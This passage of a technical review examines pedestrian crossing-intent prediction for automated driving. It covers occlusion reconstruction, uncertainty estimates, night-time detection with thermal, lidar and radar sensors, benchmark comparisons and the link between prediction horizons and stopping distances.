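M is the mask, which is one for hidden frames and zero for visible frames, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. H is the network's estimate, and V is the measured sequence with that step's level of noise added. The formula therefore uses the network's estimate for hidden frames and the noisy measurements for visible ones, which keeps the visible frames close to what the camera recorded. Without this constraint, accuracy on PIE fell by up to four points.

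### Results on PIE and JAAD

The closest competitor, a model that Zhang, Tian and Ding introduced in *TrEP* (2023), also uses only boxes and the vehicle's motion. These are the accuracies with different numbers of hidden frames:

| Model | PIE, one frame | PIE, five scattered | PIE, five in a row | JAAD, five scattered | JAAD, five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODM | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
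| TrEP | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| I3D | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| PCPA | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

ODM hardly loses accuracy as more frames are hidden, and its lead over TrEP is probably real. The paper reports separate results for hiding "one scattered frame" and "a row of one frame", but these are the same test, so any difference between the results is random variation. For the same model, accuracy differs by up to two points, which is less than ODM's lead with five frames hidden.

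With five scattered frames hidden on PIE, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.83 when the classifier received the sequence with its gaps instead of a reconstructed one. That is lower than TrEP's 0.85, so some of the gain from reconstruction only makes up for a weaker classifier. Ego speed alone gave an accuracy of 0.79.

The comparison with PCPA is less reliable. If a model has accuracy A and F1 score F, its true positives make up a share T = F(1 − A) / [2(1 − F)] of all windows, and the share of crossers lies between T and T + 1 − A. With one frame hidden on JAAD, PCPA's accuracy of 0.86 and F1 of 0.60 imply that crossers make up 10 to 25% of the windows, while ODM's accuracy and F1, both 0.88, imply 44 to 56%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, so either the two models had different test windows or their F1 scores were calculated differently. TrEP's F1 on JAAD also looks odd, because it was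 0.86 here with one frame missing but at most 0.69 in the original paper with every frame visible, even after the most uncertain predictions were left out.

### Noise, reconstruction errors and two failures

ODM is very sensitive to inaccurate boxes. The experimenters added random errors to the coordinates while five scattered frames were hidden on PIE:

| Standard deviation of the error | Accuracy |
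|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 1 pixel | 0.87 |
| 2.5 pixels | 0.83 |
| 5 pixels | 0.79 |
| 10 pixels | 0.71 |

An error of 2.5 pixels cancels the whole benefit of reconstruction. Detector boxes can easily jitter by that much, particularly on a partly hidden person.

The rebuilt boxes were also not very accurate, with an average error of about 15 pixels whether one frame was missing or five. The average covers all 15 frames, so it should grow with the number of hidden frames if the visible boxes stayed at their measured positions. Much of the error therefore seems to lie in frames the model had received. This error may do little harm because a similar shift in every frame preserves the motion, whereas random noise makes the box jump about.

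A much simpler method might fill such short gaps just as well. For the standing pedestrian in the earlier example, drawing a straight line between the boxes on either side of a five-frame gap would give an error of less than half a pixel. If the gap came at the end of the window, continuing the last motion would give an error of about one pixel, provided the pedestrian did not change speed. Comparing ODM with this method would show whether the diffusion steps are worth the extra computation.

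Both published failures are false alarms. In one, the car's own motion makes a pedestrian standing at a corner appear to drift. In the other, a pedestrian suddenly steps forward as the car approaches, and the model outputs "crossing" although the person does not intend to cross. Perfect reconstruction of missing boxes would not have prevented either error, because no missing box caused them.

### How the simulated gaps compare with parked cars

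At 30 frames per second, five frames last 0.17 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk 25 centimetres, about the width of a lamp post. Walking the length of a 4.5-metre parked car takes three seconds. In OccluRoads, a dataset by Melo and colleagues, pedestrians are hidden in 8,459 frames across 70 clips, or about 4.8 seconds per clip. A clip can contain several occlusions, and many clips are simulated, so this average is only a rough guide to how long an occlusion lasts. Even a one-second occlusion would cover ODM's entire half-second window, leaving no visible frames to base the reconstruction on.

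The gaps also fall at random times, while real obstacles hide people at particular moments. Someone who steps out between two parked cars is hidden just before entering the road, so the missing frames are the latest and most informative ones. As the paper defines it, masking also removes every input for a hidden frame, including the car's own speed and, for PCPA and I3D, the camera image. A van that hides a pedestrian doesn't stop the car from measuring its speed or the camera from recording the rest of the street.

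ODM also has an easier target than the standard benchmark, which requires predictions one to two seconds ahead. ODM predicts the label at the 16th frame, a thirtieth of a second after the last of its 15 input frames. A person that close to crossing has usually already begun to move.

A more realistic test could use the occlusion labels in PIE. Researchers could delete the boxes marked as fully hidden, keep the natural length and timing of each gap, and predict crossings one to two seconds ahead. They could then run a detector and tracker on the same video to measure how much broken tracks reduce accuracy.

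### Uncertainty estimates for hidden pedestrians

If a gap is too long to fill, the useful output is a warning that the evidence is missing. TrEP was designed to provide one. Instead of a single probability, its network outputs an amount of evidence for crossing, e₁, and another for not crossing, e₂, neither of which can be negative. The probability and the uncertainty follow from them:

p(crossing) = (e₁ + 1) / (e₁ + e₂ + 2)

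u = 2 / (e₁ + e₂ + 2)

With no evidence, p is 0.5 and u is 1. With nine units of evidence on each side, p is still 0.5 because the evidence conflicts, but u is only 0.1 because there is plenty of it. The probability is the same in both cases, so u is needed to tell them apart, and it should be high for a hidden pedestrian.

In practice, u may add less information than its formula allows. In all six example images in the TrEP paper, the probability of the chosen answer equals 1 − u/2, apart from rounding. This happens when all the evidence supports one answer, and u then adds nothing to the probability. One of the images shows a child whom an adult is taking across the road. The model had no evidence either way, so p was 0.5 and u was 1.

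Leaving out uncertain predictions did raise the scores. When Zhang and colleagues dropped every prediction with u above 0.6, they kept 89% of the JAAD windows, and accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.91. These figures imply that the model was right in only about 64% of the dropped windows. On PIE they kept 96% of the windows, and accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.93.

They also checked whether the model was uncertain about the same pedestrians that human annotators disagreed about. On PSI, a dataset with intention labels for every frame, uncertainty and human disagreement had a correlation of 0.60. On PIE the correlation was −0.17, so the model was slightly more certain where people disagreed more. None of these tests measured the effect of occlusion separately, and the ODM comparison includes no uncertainties for TrEP. It would be easy to check whether u rises as more frames are missing.

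An example from 2026 shows why this matters. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, present a model that estimates both a crossing probability and how far each case lies from its training data. These are its outputs for three frames from PSI 2.0, the larger version of the dataset:

| Scene | Crossing probability | Distance from training data |
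|---|---|---|
| Walking across a marked crossing | 0.78 | 26.5 |
| Lower body hidden by parked cars | 0.23 | 26.8 |
| Paused near parked cars, conflicting cues | 0.40 | 119 |

By this measure, the half-hidden pedestrian is as ordinary as the one in full view on the crossing. The paper does not give the true label for the frame, so 0.23 may have been correct, but the low uncertainty is still a concern. The model receives no video, only a list of features such as gaze, distance to the kerb and nearby traffic, some of them taken from people's written descriptions of the scene. If these features look normal, the distance used to measure uncertainty stays small even though the legs are hidden from the camera.

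The low probability is also hard to explain by occlusion alone. The model's published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 60% of the PSI 2.0 test examples are labelled "crossing". Losing sight of someone's legs should move the estimate towards that share, not far below it. Other features probably lowered the output, unless the model had learned to treat missing information as a sign of not crossing.

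Across the PSI 2.0 test set, the distance was only moderately good at identifying errors. A wrong prediction had a larger distance than a right one 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Excluding the riskiest 20% of cases raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.75. A car must still respond to the pedestrians in those excluded cases, so it needs a fallback, such as slowing down until it has a clear view.

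### Inferring unseen pedestrians from other drivers

A car has no track for a person its cameras have never seen, so its predictions have to start from the places where someone could be hidden. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) defines the hidden area as every part of the map that the sensors cannot see and no known object occupies. Other vehicles or roadside cameras could report what is there, but according to the paper, these reports cannot resolve every occlusion.

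Another driver's behaviour can also suggest that a pedestrian is hidden from view. If the car in the next lane brakes before a zebra crossing, its driver may have seen someone. Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, used this idea to estimate which parts of the road were occupied. Five people drove a simulator through 1,440 encounters, in half of which a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop. The team sorted the driving into ten patterns of speed, acceleration and distance to the crossing, then counted how often each pattern occurred when a given patch of road was occupied. They used Bayes' rule to convert these counts into the probability that the patch is occupied, given how the driver behaves. The resulting maps had an average error score of 0.17, compared with 1.09 for maps from the car's sensors alone.

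The results on real traffic from JAAD were mixed. The team treated the recording car as the other driver and measured how much probability the method assigned to the pedestrian's true position. Spreading the probability evenly over the hidden area gave 0.064.

| Driver's behaviour | Probability at the true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Decelerating | 0.080 |
| Accelerating | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
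| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stopped car was very informative about the pedestrian's position. But when the driver was moving fast, the method gave that position only 1/32 of the probability an even guess would have given it. Afolabi and colleagues attribute this partly to having too few examples. But a driver may also fail to notice a pedestrian, or notice and not yield, and a car that relied on that driver would make the same mistake.

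Much depends on local habits, as an invented example shows. Suppose 2% of the vans near crossings hide a pedestrian, and drivers brake there for other reasons 10% of the time.

| | Drivers usually yield | Drivers seldom yield |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a driver brakes for a pedestrian | 70% | 15% |
| Probability of a hidden pedestrian if the driver brakes | 12.5% | 3% |
| Probability if the driver does not brake | 0.7% | 1.9% |

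Drivers' behaviour gives almost no information about hidden pedestrians where drivers seldom yield, as on the Indian roads described earlier. On such roads, a model trained in a city where drivers do yield would underestimate the chance of a hidden pedestrian when a car drives on.

The same behaviour can also have several causes. A driver may keep a constant speed both in dense traffic and on an open road, as Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*. Their method therefore learns several possible maps for each driver and combines the evidence from all the drivers in view.

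Melo and colleagues added clues from the scene, such as zebra crossings, vegetation and brake lights. Their method links these clues in a graph and applies Bayes' rule to predict whether a pedestrian will be hidden in the scene 30 frames (1.2 seconds) later. It reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.49 and 0.51 for two networks that received only images.

That gap partly reflects the inputs, since the method received labels for facts the other networks had to extract from pixels. The test set had only 17 clips, nine of them simulated. A frame counted as "occluded" only if a standard detector had missed a pedestrian whom a human reviewer then found, so the label partly measures that detector's weaknesses. Trained on simulated clips and tested on real ones, the method had an F1 of 0.80.

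Results on larger datasets are less encouraging. *Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) places a grid of points 1.5 metres apart over the hidden areas in recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. Its model, MatchInformer, predicts whether each point holds a car, a cyclist, a pedestrian or nothing. An earlier model, SceneInformer, flagged so many points that fewer than two in 100 were correct. MatchInformer matches each real road user to a single point during training, so it learns not to flag the same road user at several points.

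It still scored low, between 0.28 and 0.40 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, depending on how much of the scene was hidden. SceneInformer scored between 0.18 and 0.27. Predictions counted as correct within 2 metres. These figures combine all types of road user, so they do not show how well either model finds pedestrians. In one example, both models located a car that had been visible before it disappeared but missed another that had been hidden from the start.

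### Keeping a possible pedestrian in mind

A good estimate of whether a pedestrian is hidden doesn't help if the car discards it too early. A standard filter lowers the probability of a pedestrian every moment that nobody appears. This is correct for a place in view, but not for the space behind a van, where the car couldn't see a pedestrian anyway. The planner in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) counts the absence of a pedestrian as evidence only once the possible hiding place has come into view. In one simulated run without this rule, the estimate fell to zero, and the car accelerated and hit the pedestrian who emerged about four seconds into the run.

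They also varied the probability with which the planner started:

| Starting probability of a hidden pedestrian | Runs with a collision | Average time to pass without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

Slowing to a fixed speed near the obstacle led to collisions in 41.3% of runs. But all five test scenarios involved a pedestrian, which favours a high starting probability. If only one van in 100 hid someone, a planner that always started with a probability of 0.8 might lose about two seconds at each of the other 99. Chen and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could set the starting probability from the scene, for example by raising it when a bus has stopped at a crossing. They did not test in their simulation whether such a model could estimate this probability accurately enough.

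## Night and poor light: evidence up to 2026

Darkness can hide a pedestrian even when nothing blocks the camera's view. The camera usually still records a faint, noisy figure, but each later step of the software loses more of it.

### From a dark image to a wrong prediction

At night less light reaches the sensor, so random noise makes up more of the image. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. In *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed the same roads by day and by night. At night they cut the frame rate from ten frames per second to six to allow longer exposures, and they drove at about 14 km/h to avoid blur.

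The length of the blur is the speed of the image multiplied by the exposure time. In the earlier example, a pedestrian 20 metres away who walks away from the car's path moves across the image at 150 pixels per second. An exposure of a thousandth of a second blurs her by 0.15 pixels, and one of a thirtieth of a second by 5 pixels, which is almost half the height of her head. Glare from a headlight or a lit billboard drives the pixels that face it to their maximum value, and any detail there is lost.

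The detector then gives each possible person a confidence score and drops those below a threshold. A faint figure can score close to that threshold, so the detector keeps it in some frames and drops it in others. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026), a dataset paper on night-time dashcam video, includes a short sample of its detector's output. The detector found one person in only 10 of 17 consecutive frames, although the person was 150 to 185 pixels tall. A standard 16-frame window from such a track would have large gaps. The tracker also sometimes gave the same person a new identity after a gap.

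If the tracker keeps hold of the pedestrian, the pose estimator has to find joints in a dark, blurred image, and may misplace them or swap left and right. The predictor then receives jittery bounding boxes and an unreliable heading. If the tracker loses the pedestrian, the predictor has no output for that person, and a planner that treats a missing output as "not crossing" will drive on.

### Why contrast can matter more than brightness

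What a detector needs is a difference between the pedestrian and the background that is large compared with the noise. A camera pixel counts electrons released by incoming light. Light arrives at random, so a pixel with an average count of N typically varies by about √N. If N_p is the average count for the pedestrian and N_b the count for the background, the ratio of signal to noise for one pair of pixels is

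|N_p − N_b| / √(N_p + N_b)

The counts in this table are invented, and they leave out the noise that the camera's electronics add:

| Scene | Pedestrian | Background | Difference | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, in front of a wall | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 95 | 10.5 |
| Night, in front of the same wall | 40 | 50 | 10 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Night, a lamp makes both equally bright | 500 | 500 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
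| Night, in front of a lit shop window | 40 | 1,000 | 960 | 32 | 30 |

The pedestrian in front of the shop window is as dark as the one in front of the wall, but stands out almost 30 times as clearly. The lamp makes the pedestrian more than 12 times brighter and removes the contrast with the background, although in a real scene shadows and folds in the clothes would still give some clues.

In a NightSteps clip similar to the case in the last row, a poorly lit person in Tokyo stands at the roadside in front of a bright shop window. Every person and AI system that judged the clip was right. A silhouette shows where someone is and whether their legs are moving, but often not which way they are facing.

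Larger objects are also easier to detect in poor light, because averaging over n pixels improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n. A body that covers several hundred pixels can therefore be detectable in an image where a 16-pixel head is unreadable. As the light fades, a predictor is likely to lose the head direction before it loses the whole person.

### The shortage of night footage

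Takken and You found no night footage in PIE and three night clips among the 347 in JAAD. TITAN, the Tokyo dataset, appears from its documentation to consist of daytime recordings.

An exception is the Indian dataset of Bokkasam and colleagues, on which three predictors lost 9 to 14 points of AUC at night. But those predictors received hand-drawn bounding boxes, so the loss doesn't include the effects of missed detections and broken tracks, the first two problems in the chain.

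### A test of Global PCPA in different light

A smaller experiment had already tested the 2021 model, Global PCPA, at night. For *WatchPed* (2022), Abbasi, Imran and colleagues filmed 255 clips in Memphis, Tennessee, in sun, cloud, rain and darkness. Each clip shows a car approaching a pedestrian who wears a smartwatch. The team trained Global PCPA on JAAD and most of these clips, then tested it on the remaining fifth. They also built a model, WatchPed, that uses the watch's movements as well as the video.

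| Light | Global PCPA: accuracy | Precision | Recall | WatchPed: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Rainy | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Night | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

Global PCPA was more accurate at night than in sunshine, which surprised the researchers. They found that the model often could not make a prediction at night because the pedestrian was barely visible. Their scoring counted every missing prediction as "not crossing", so all the people who stayed on the pavement counted as successes. Precision was perfect for the same reason, since a model that rarely outputs "crossing" rarely gives a false alarm. Recall is a better measure here, and the model missed 63% of the crossings at night.

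It is hard to tell how much of this was due to darkness. Recall was also poor in sunshine, and it was best in the rain. Distance had a much larger effect than light. Global PCPA found 90% of crossings at about 20 metres, 30% between 20 and 70 metres, and none beyond 70 metres. If the night clips happened to show people slightly farther away, this alone could explain the nine-point drop from sun to night. The test set has only about 51 clips, roughly a dozen for each kind of light.

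### PIP-Net outside PIE

PIP-Net, a crossing predictor from 2025, combines the usual inputs with estimated depth and a map that separates individual people and vehicles. It was trained on PIE, and its accuracy fell from 0.92 there to 0.73 on 184 pedestrians from Waymo recordings, some made at night or in bad weather. Of those pedestrians, 129 did not cross, so always answering "not crossing" would have scored 0.70. Ten older models scored lower than that, between 0.52 and 0.65.

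That drop combines the effects of a new city, new cameras, weather and darkness, and the developers gave no separate score for the night clips. PIP-Net was wrong in both night examples they showed. Takken and You report that the model made more errors at night and that its view of the scene was less consistent over time, because it could mistake pedestrians for part of the background.

The developers blamed both poor maps and depth estimates in low light and a lack of night examples in training. The second explanation is plausible for a model trained on PIE. Separating the two would require training the same model with and without night clips. Other researchers cannot easily do this because, according to Takken and You, the single-camera test set was never released.

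### NightSteps

NightSteps, by Takken and You (November 2026), is the first crossing dataset in this report made up entirely of night footage. They recorded an hour of driving in Amsterdam and took YouTube videos of night drives through Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Madrid, New York and Tokyo. They cut about 6 hours and 40 minutes of video down to roughly 70 minutes, ran a standard detector and tracker on it, and labelled 244 pedestrians, 61 of whom crossed.

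For a first test they chose 115 people, 32 of whom crossed. Each person appears in a two-second clip with a box and a number, and the clip ends just before the person does or does not start to cross. Five people with driving licences judged all the clips. So did two general AI systems, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two rows are calculated from the number of crossers:

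| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, average | 88.17% | 75.54% | 85.62% | 80.21% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79.13% | 61.76% | 65.63% | 63.64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.00% | 35.42% | 53.13% | 42.50% |
| Always "not crossing" | 72.2% | none | 0% | 0% |
| Always "crossing" | 27.8% | 27.8% | 100% | 43.5% |

Gemini did worse than always answering "crossing" and worse than always answering "not crossing", when compared with each on the measure that most favours that answer. It found 17 of the 32 crossers and raised 31 false alarms. ChatGPT found 21 with 13 false alarms, so it clearly had some ability to tell the two groups apart, but it was right about only eight more clips than always answering "not crossing" would be. With 115 clips, its score is consistent with a true accuracy of about 71% to 86%.

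The results for single cities are even weaker evidence, because each city has only four to eight crossers and chance could produce large differences. ChatGPT was right about all 20 clips from Tokyo and 13 of 20 from Buenos Aires, while Gemini was right about 7 of 15 from Amsterdam. Takken and You suggest that street lighting and the layout of crossings partly explain the differences.

The way the two systems received the clips may also have lowered their scores. Takken and You joined the clips from each city into one video, with a black screen between clips giving the next person's number, and used a single chat and prompt for everything. A wrong answer could therefore come from following the wrong person or mixing up two clips.

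### What went wrong in individual clips

In a clip from New York, a dimly lit pedestrian passes behind a lamppost, and the detector briefly loses her. All five people correctly expected her to cross, but Gemini did not. ChatGPT must also have been right, because it identified everyone who crossed in New York. Darkness probably made the effect of the occlusion worse, since a faint figure is harder to find again after being hidden.

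Gemini performed worst in Amsterdam. The example from that city shows several people close together in poor light. Gemini predicted that one of them would cross in front of the car, but that person stayed put. In a group like this, dark figures blend together, and a system can easily attribute one person's movement to another.

Other errors had little to do with darkness. In the Madrid clip, a pedestrian waits at a red light and crosses when it turns green. Everyone was wrong, because the video did not show the light change. In Buenos Aires, a well-lit pedestrian comes out quickly from behind a large object and stops at the last moment. Both AI systems were right, but all five people were wrong. In Hong Kong, the car approaches fast and the detector finds a person late, which leaves little time to observe them. ChatGPT wrongly predicted a crossing, while Gemini and the five people were right.

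These clips would probably be difficult in daylight too, but NightSteps has no matching daytime clips to check this. Its scores therefore measure how well people and AI systems did at night, but not how much better they would have done in daylight.

The clips may also be easier than real driving at night. Takken and You kept segments in which pedestrians are clearly visible, and pedestrians the detector missed could not be labelled. Each clip ends just before the crossing, which makes prediction easier than in the standard benchmark, where clips end one to two seconds earlier. However, one person assigned all the labels, so some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

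Takken and You tested two general models from earlier in 2026 but no specialised crossing predictors. Some of these predictors would need the car's speed, which the dataset lacks, and most would need a separate pose estimator. OpenAI and Google have since released newer general models, which may have narrowed the gap to human performance, but no results for them on NightSteps seem to be public yet.

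### Better detection and better prediction

Most work on night driving tries to detect pedestrians more reliably. Crossing predictors need reliable detection, but only part of an improvement in detection may carry through to the planner.

Suppose 100 people cross in front of a car at night. The detector tracks 70 of them in time, and the predictor is correct for 80% of those, so the car anticipates 56 crossings. A better camera raises the number of people tracked to 90. The additional 20 are the faintest, and the predictor is correct for only half of them, so tracking 20 more people raises the number of anticipated crossings by only 10, to 66.

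Researchers could measure this directly by running one predictor on the same night video three times, with tracks from an ordinary detector, an improved detector and human annotators. If the annotators' tracks raised the score a lot, better detection would be the most promising remedy. If they hardly helped, the difficulty would lie in pose, heading or the scene.

### More night data for training

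Training on more images taken at night is a simple remedy, but people find it hard to label pedestrians they can barely see. For LLVIP, a dataset of night-time street images, annotators had to look at matching thermal images to draw the boxes around pedestrians.

Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues (2026), in *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection*, automated the labelling of people in low-light images. They mounted a thermal camera next to an ordinary colour camera and drove around Helsinki and Espoo for 60 hours. A detector finds people in the thermal image, and the software copies each bounding box to the colour image taken within ten milliseconds. The method keeps a frame for training if all its confident detections are large enough or if it seems to contain nobody, and discards frames with small or doubtful figures.

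Detectors trained on these labels outperformed ready-made ones in a test on 1,400 hand-labelled night images from a different area. They also beat detectors trained on only 441 hand-labelled images, but the quantity of data may explain that difference. Discarding the frames with small figures probably leaves the detectors with few examples of distant pedestrians to learn from.

This experiment did not study crossing, but the same equipment could help with it. A thermal camera could supply continuous tracks of people who keep disappearing from the colour video, and annotators could then mark who crosses. Night data alone may not close the gap, because the Indian dataset includes night footage and scores still fell after dark.

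### Image enhancement and the 2025 work on bad weather

Enhancement software brightens a dark image or removes noise before the detector receives it. Multiplying every pixel by ten makes the picture easier to see, but it also multiplies the noise, so the ratios in the table above stay the same. Smoothing reduces noise but also removes small details, such as the direction a head is facing. A network can also fill in what a typical street looks like, but in doing so it may add or remove details that matter.

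Brightening can still help a detector trained only on daytime images, because it makes the input more like those images. However, *AMIEOD* (2026), a system that picks one of several enhancement methods for each image, notes that enhanced images still differ from truly well-lit ones. *A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025) explains that this mismatch often lowers accuracy when the enhancement and the detector were developed separately. Methods that score well on image quality can produce poor detection results. In one of the review's examples, a detector gained only 1.2 points on LLVIP.

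Wang and colleagues' DarkDriving dataset is poorly suited to measuring the effect of light on crossing prediction, even though its day and night images are closely matched. An automated car followed the same route by day and by night on a closed test site, which produced 9,538 pairs of images taken within a few centimetres of each other. The team labelled only cars, and removed pairs in which moving people or vehicles appeared in just one of the two images. The matching also broke up the order of the frames, so there are no half-second windows to give to a predictor.

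Elgazwy, Elgazzar and Khamis (2025) combine image enhancement with crossing prediction in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intentions in Adverse Weather With Self-Attention Models*. Their system checks each image for defects caused by bad weather and corrects them if necessary. A transformer, a network that weighs all parts of a sequence against one another, then predicts whether the pedestrian will cross. The paper reports better results than earlier models on JAAD and a very short running time.

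JAAD is a weak test of this idea because its average score mostly reflects ordinary daytime clips. *Intention prediction of pedestrians in challenging weather conditions using deep learning*, a thesis on the same approach, reports an accuracy of 69% on the subset with behaviour labels and 82% on the full set. The subset result is about six points better than always answering "crossing", but the full-set result is no better than always answering "not crossing". Comparing scores on rainy or dark clips with and without the enhancement would be a much better test.

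*Spatio-temporal Interactive Pedestrian Intention Prediction with Illumination Transformation* describes a predictor that uses a generative network to produce images of the same scene in several kinds of light. Such images could teach a model to rely less on brightness. But they keep the original bounding boxes, so a predictor trained on them would not necessarily learn to handle the broken tracks in real night footage.

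### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera is the most direct remedy for low contrast in the colour image. It records the long-wave infrared radiation that warm objects emit, so it works without street lighting and headlights don't dazzle it. A person stands out if their skin and clothes are warmer or colder than the background.

Thermal imaging has practical drawbacks. Windscreen glass blocks the radiation, so Bouzoulas and colleagues had to put their camera on the roof. Two cameras side by side also record the street from slightly different positions, and the images from theirs lined up exactly only at a distance of 20 metres. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that thermal images are coarse and contain little texture, which makes small objects hard to tell apart. The camera in Helsinki spreads 640 pixels over 75 degrees. An adult 60 metres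 away would be about 12 pixels tall, with a head less than 2 pixels high. That may be enough to find the person but hardly enough to tell which way they are facing.

Many systems therefore combine thermal and colour images. *NatureFusion* (2026) introduces a useful measure, the share of pedestrians missed in the colour image that a detector finds in the combined one. Combining images can also make a detector miss someone it would otherwise have found, so this measure is best read alongside an ordinary detection score. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) reports the share of missed pedestrians separately for day and night. Its main test covers only people who are taller than 55 pixels and at most partly hidden. With the camera from the earlier examples, an adult appears that tall only within about 31 metres.

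Thermal images can also improve the map of the scene, which failed in PIP-Net at night. The models in *Frequency-Guided Fusion For RGB-Thermal Semantic Segmentation* (2026) labelled the pixels of night images more accurately than those of daytime images, by 8.5 points for the smallest model. The day and night images show different scenes, so darkness is unlikely to have made the task easier. But the result suggests that a thermal camera could keep the map usable after dark. None of these three papers tests whether a better map or a more complete set of detections improves crossing prediction.

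The smartwatch is the only remedy shown to improve crossing prediction at night. In Abbasi and colleagues' test, it raised recall in the dark from 0.37 to 0.68 and also helped at long distances. The watch measures the wearer's movement 50 times per second and would send the data to the car by radio. A car could not depend on receiving this data, because many pedestrians will have no suitable device or not want to share its data. Still, the experiment supports the idea that the predictor lacked information about movement, which other sensors might supply.

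### Lidar and radar

Lidar measures distance by timing its own laser pulses, so it works as well in darkness as by day. It provides the distance Z needed to correct for the car's own motion. The lidar on Wang and colleagues' car is accurate to about 2 centimetres, and someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres in half a second. The car could therefore tell a walking person from a standing one, even if the measured centre of the body shifts by 10 centimetres as different parts reflect the laser.

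Lidar shows much less of the body. That sensor has 128 rows spread over 40 degrees. If the rows are evenly spaced, about 15 fall on an adult 20 metres away and five on one at 60 metres. Five rows can show a person-sized object, but not where it is looking.

Radar also works in the dark and measures speed directly, but only along the line between the sensor and the object. If the pedestrian 3 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead walks along the pavement at 1.5 metres per second, the radar measures almost 1.5 metres per second once the car's own motion is subtracted. If the pedestrian walks towards the car's path at the same pace, it measures only 0.2 metres per second. Movement towards the car's path matters most but is the hardest to measure this way, so the radar would have to track the pedestrian's change in position or detect the swing of the arms and legs.

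Combining lidar with a camera has improved pedestrian detection, as Bouzoulas and colleagues recount, but there is still no published evidence that it improves crossing prediction at night. The Waymo recordings used for PIP-Net included lidar and radar, so a test was possible, but PIP-Net used only the cameras and left the other sensors for later work.

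## Consequences for automated driving: braking, crashes and safety tests

A prediction is useful only if it leaves the car enough road to act on it. Suppose a car travels at speed v, needs t seconds before its brakes take effect, and then slows at a constant rate a. It comes to a halt after

stopping distance = vt + v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car covers 6.9 metres before the brakes take effect and 13.8 metres while slowing down, or about 21 metres in all. At its initial speed it would cover that distance in 1.5 seconds, so to stop in time it has to start reacting at least that long before it would reach the pedestrian.

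| Initial speed | Stopping distance | Distance divided by initial speed | Impact speed if the car reacts 1 second ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 1.1 s | 12 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 1.5 s | 35 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 37 m | 1.9 s | 56 km/h |

A correct warning one second ahead comes too late for a full stop at any of the three speeds. Under these assumptions, one second is enough only below 25 km/h. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 5 metres per second squared, stopping from 50 km/h takes 26 metres.

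The times to event in the crossing benchmark end when the pedestrian starts to cross, not when the car arrives, so they are not directly comparable with these figures. Someone standing 2 metres from the car's path needs 1.3 seconds to walk into it, so a prediction made one second before the first step gives the car 2.3 seconds. If the pedestrian steps off the kerb right beside the lane, the same prediction gives the car hardly more than one second, yet both predictions count equally towards the F1 score.

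### Predicting two to four seconds ahead

Vinkestijn and You designed GLANCE-LT (November 2026) to predict crossings two to four seconds ahead. They give stopping times of 2.5 to 3.4 seconds for a surprised driver at 30 to 70 km/h. Those times make sense only as stopping distances divided by the initial speed, like those in the table, and they imply that the driver takes more than 1.5 seconds to react. An automated car with a half-second delay needs 1.1 to 1.9 seconds at the same speeds. Their case for longer prediction is therefore stronger for a system that warns a human driver than for a car that brakes by itself.

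An automated car would still benefit from more time, because it could brake gently. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h, a distance it would cover in 2.8 seconds at its initial speed.

GLANCE-LT combines two estimates. For the first, a vision-language model receives eight of the 16 frames as a single picture, with a red box around the pedestrian, and a sentence about the car's speed. The prompt asks it to check seven cues, such as where the head points, whether the person is waiting and what colour the traffic light is, and then to answer yes or no. The system uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words:

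q = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The second estimate, p, comes from an older model such as TrEP. The final score is a weighted sum, βp + (1 − β)q. These are the results on PIE:

| Time to event | TrEP alone: F1 | Vision-language model alone: F1 | Both: F1 | Both: accuracy | Both: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 2 s | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 3 s | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
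| 4 s | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

On its own, the vision-language model did worse than TrEP, but adding it to TrEP helped at every time horizon, most of all at three seconds. The prompt's list of cues seems to matter. When Vinkestijn and You removed it, the combined F1 at four seconds fell to 0.62, the same as TrEP alone.

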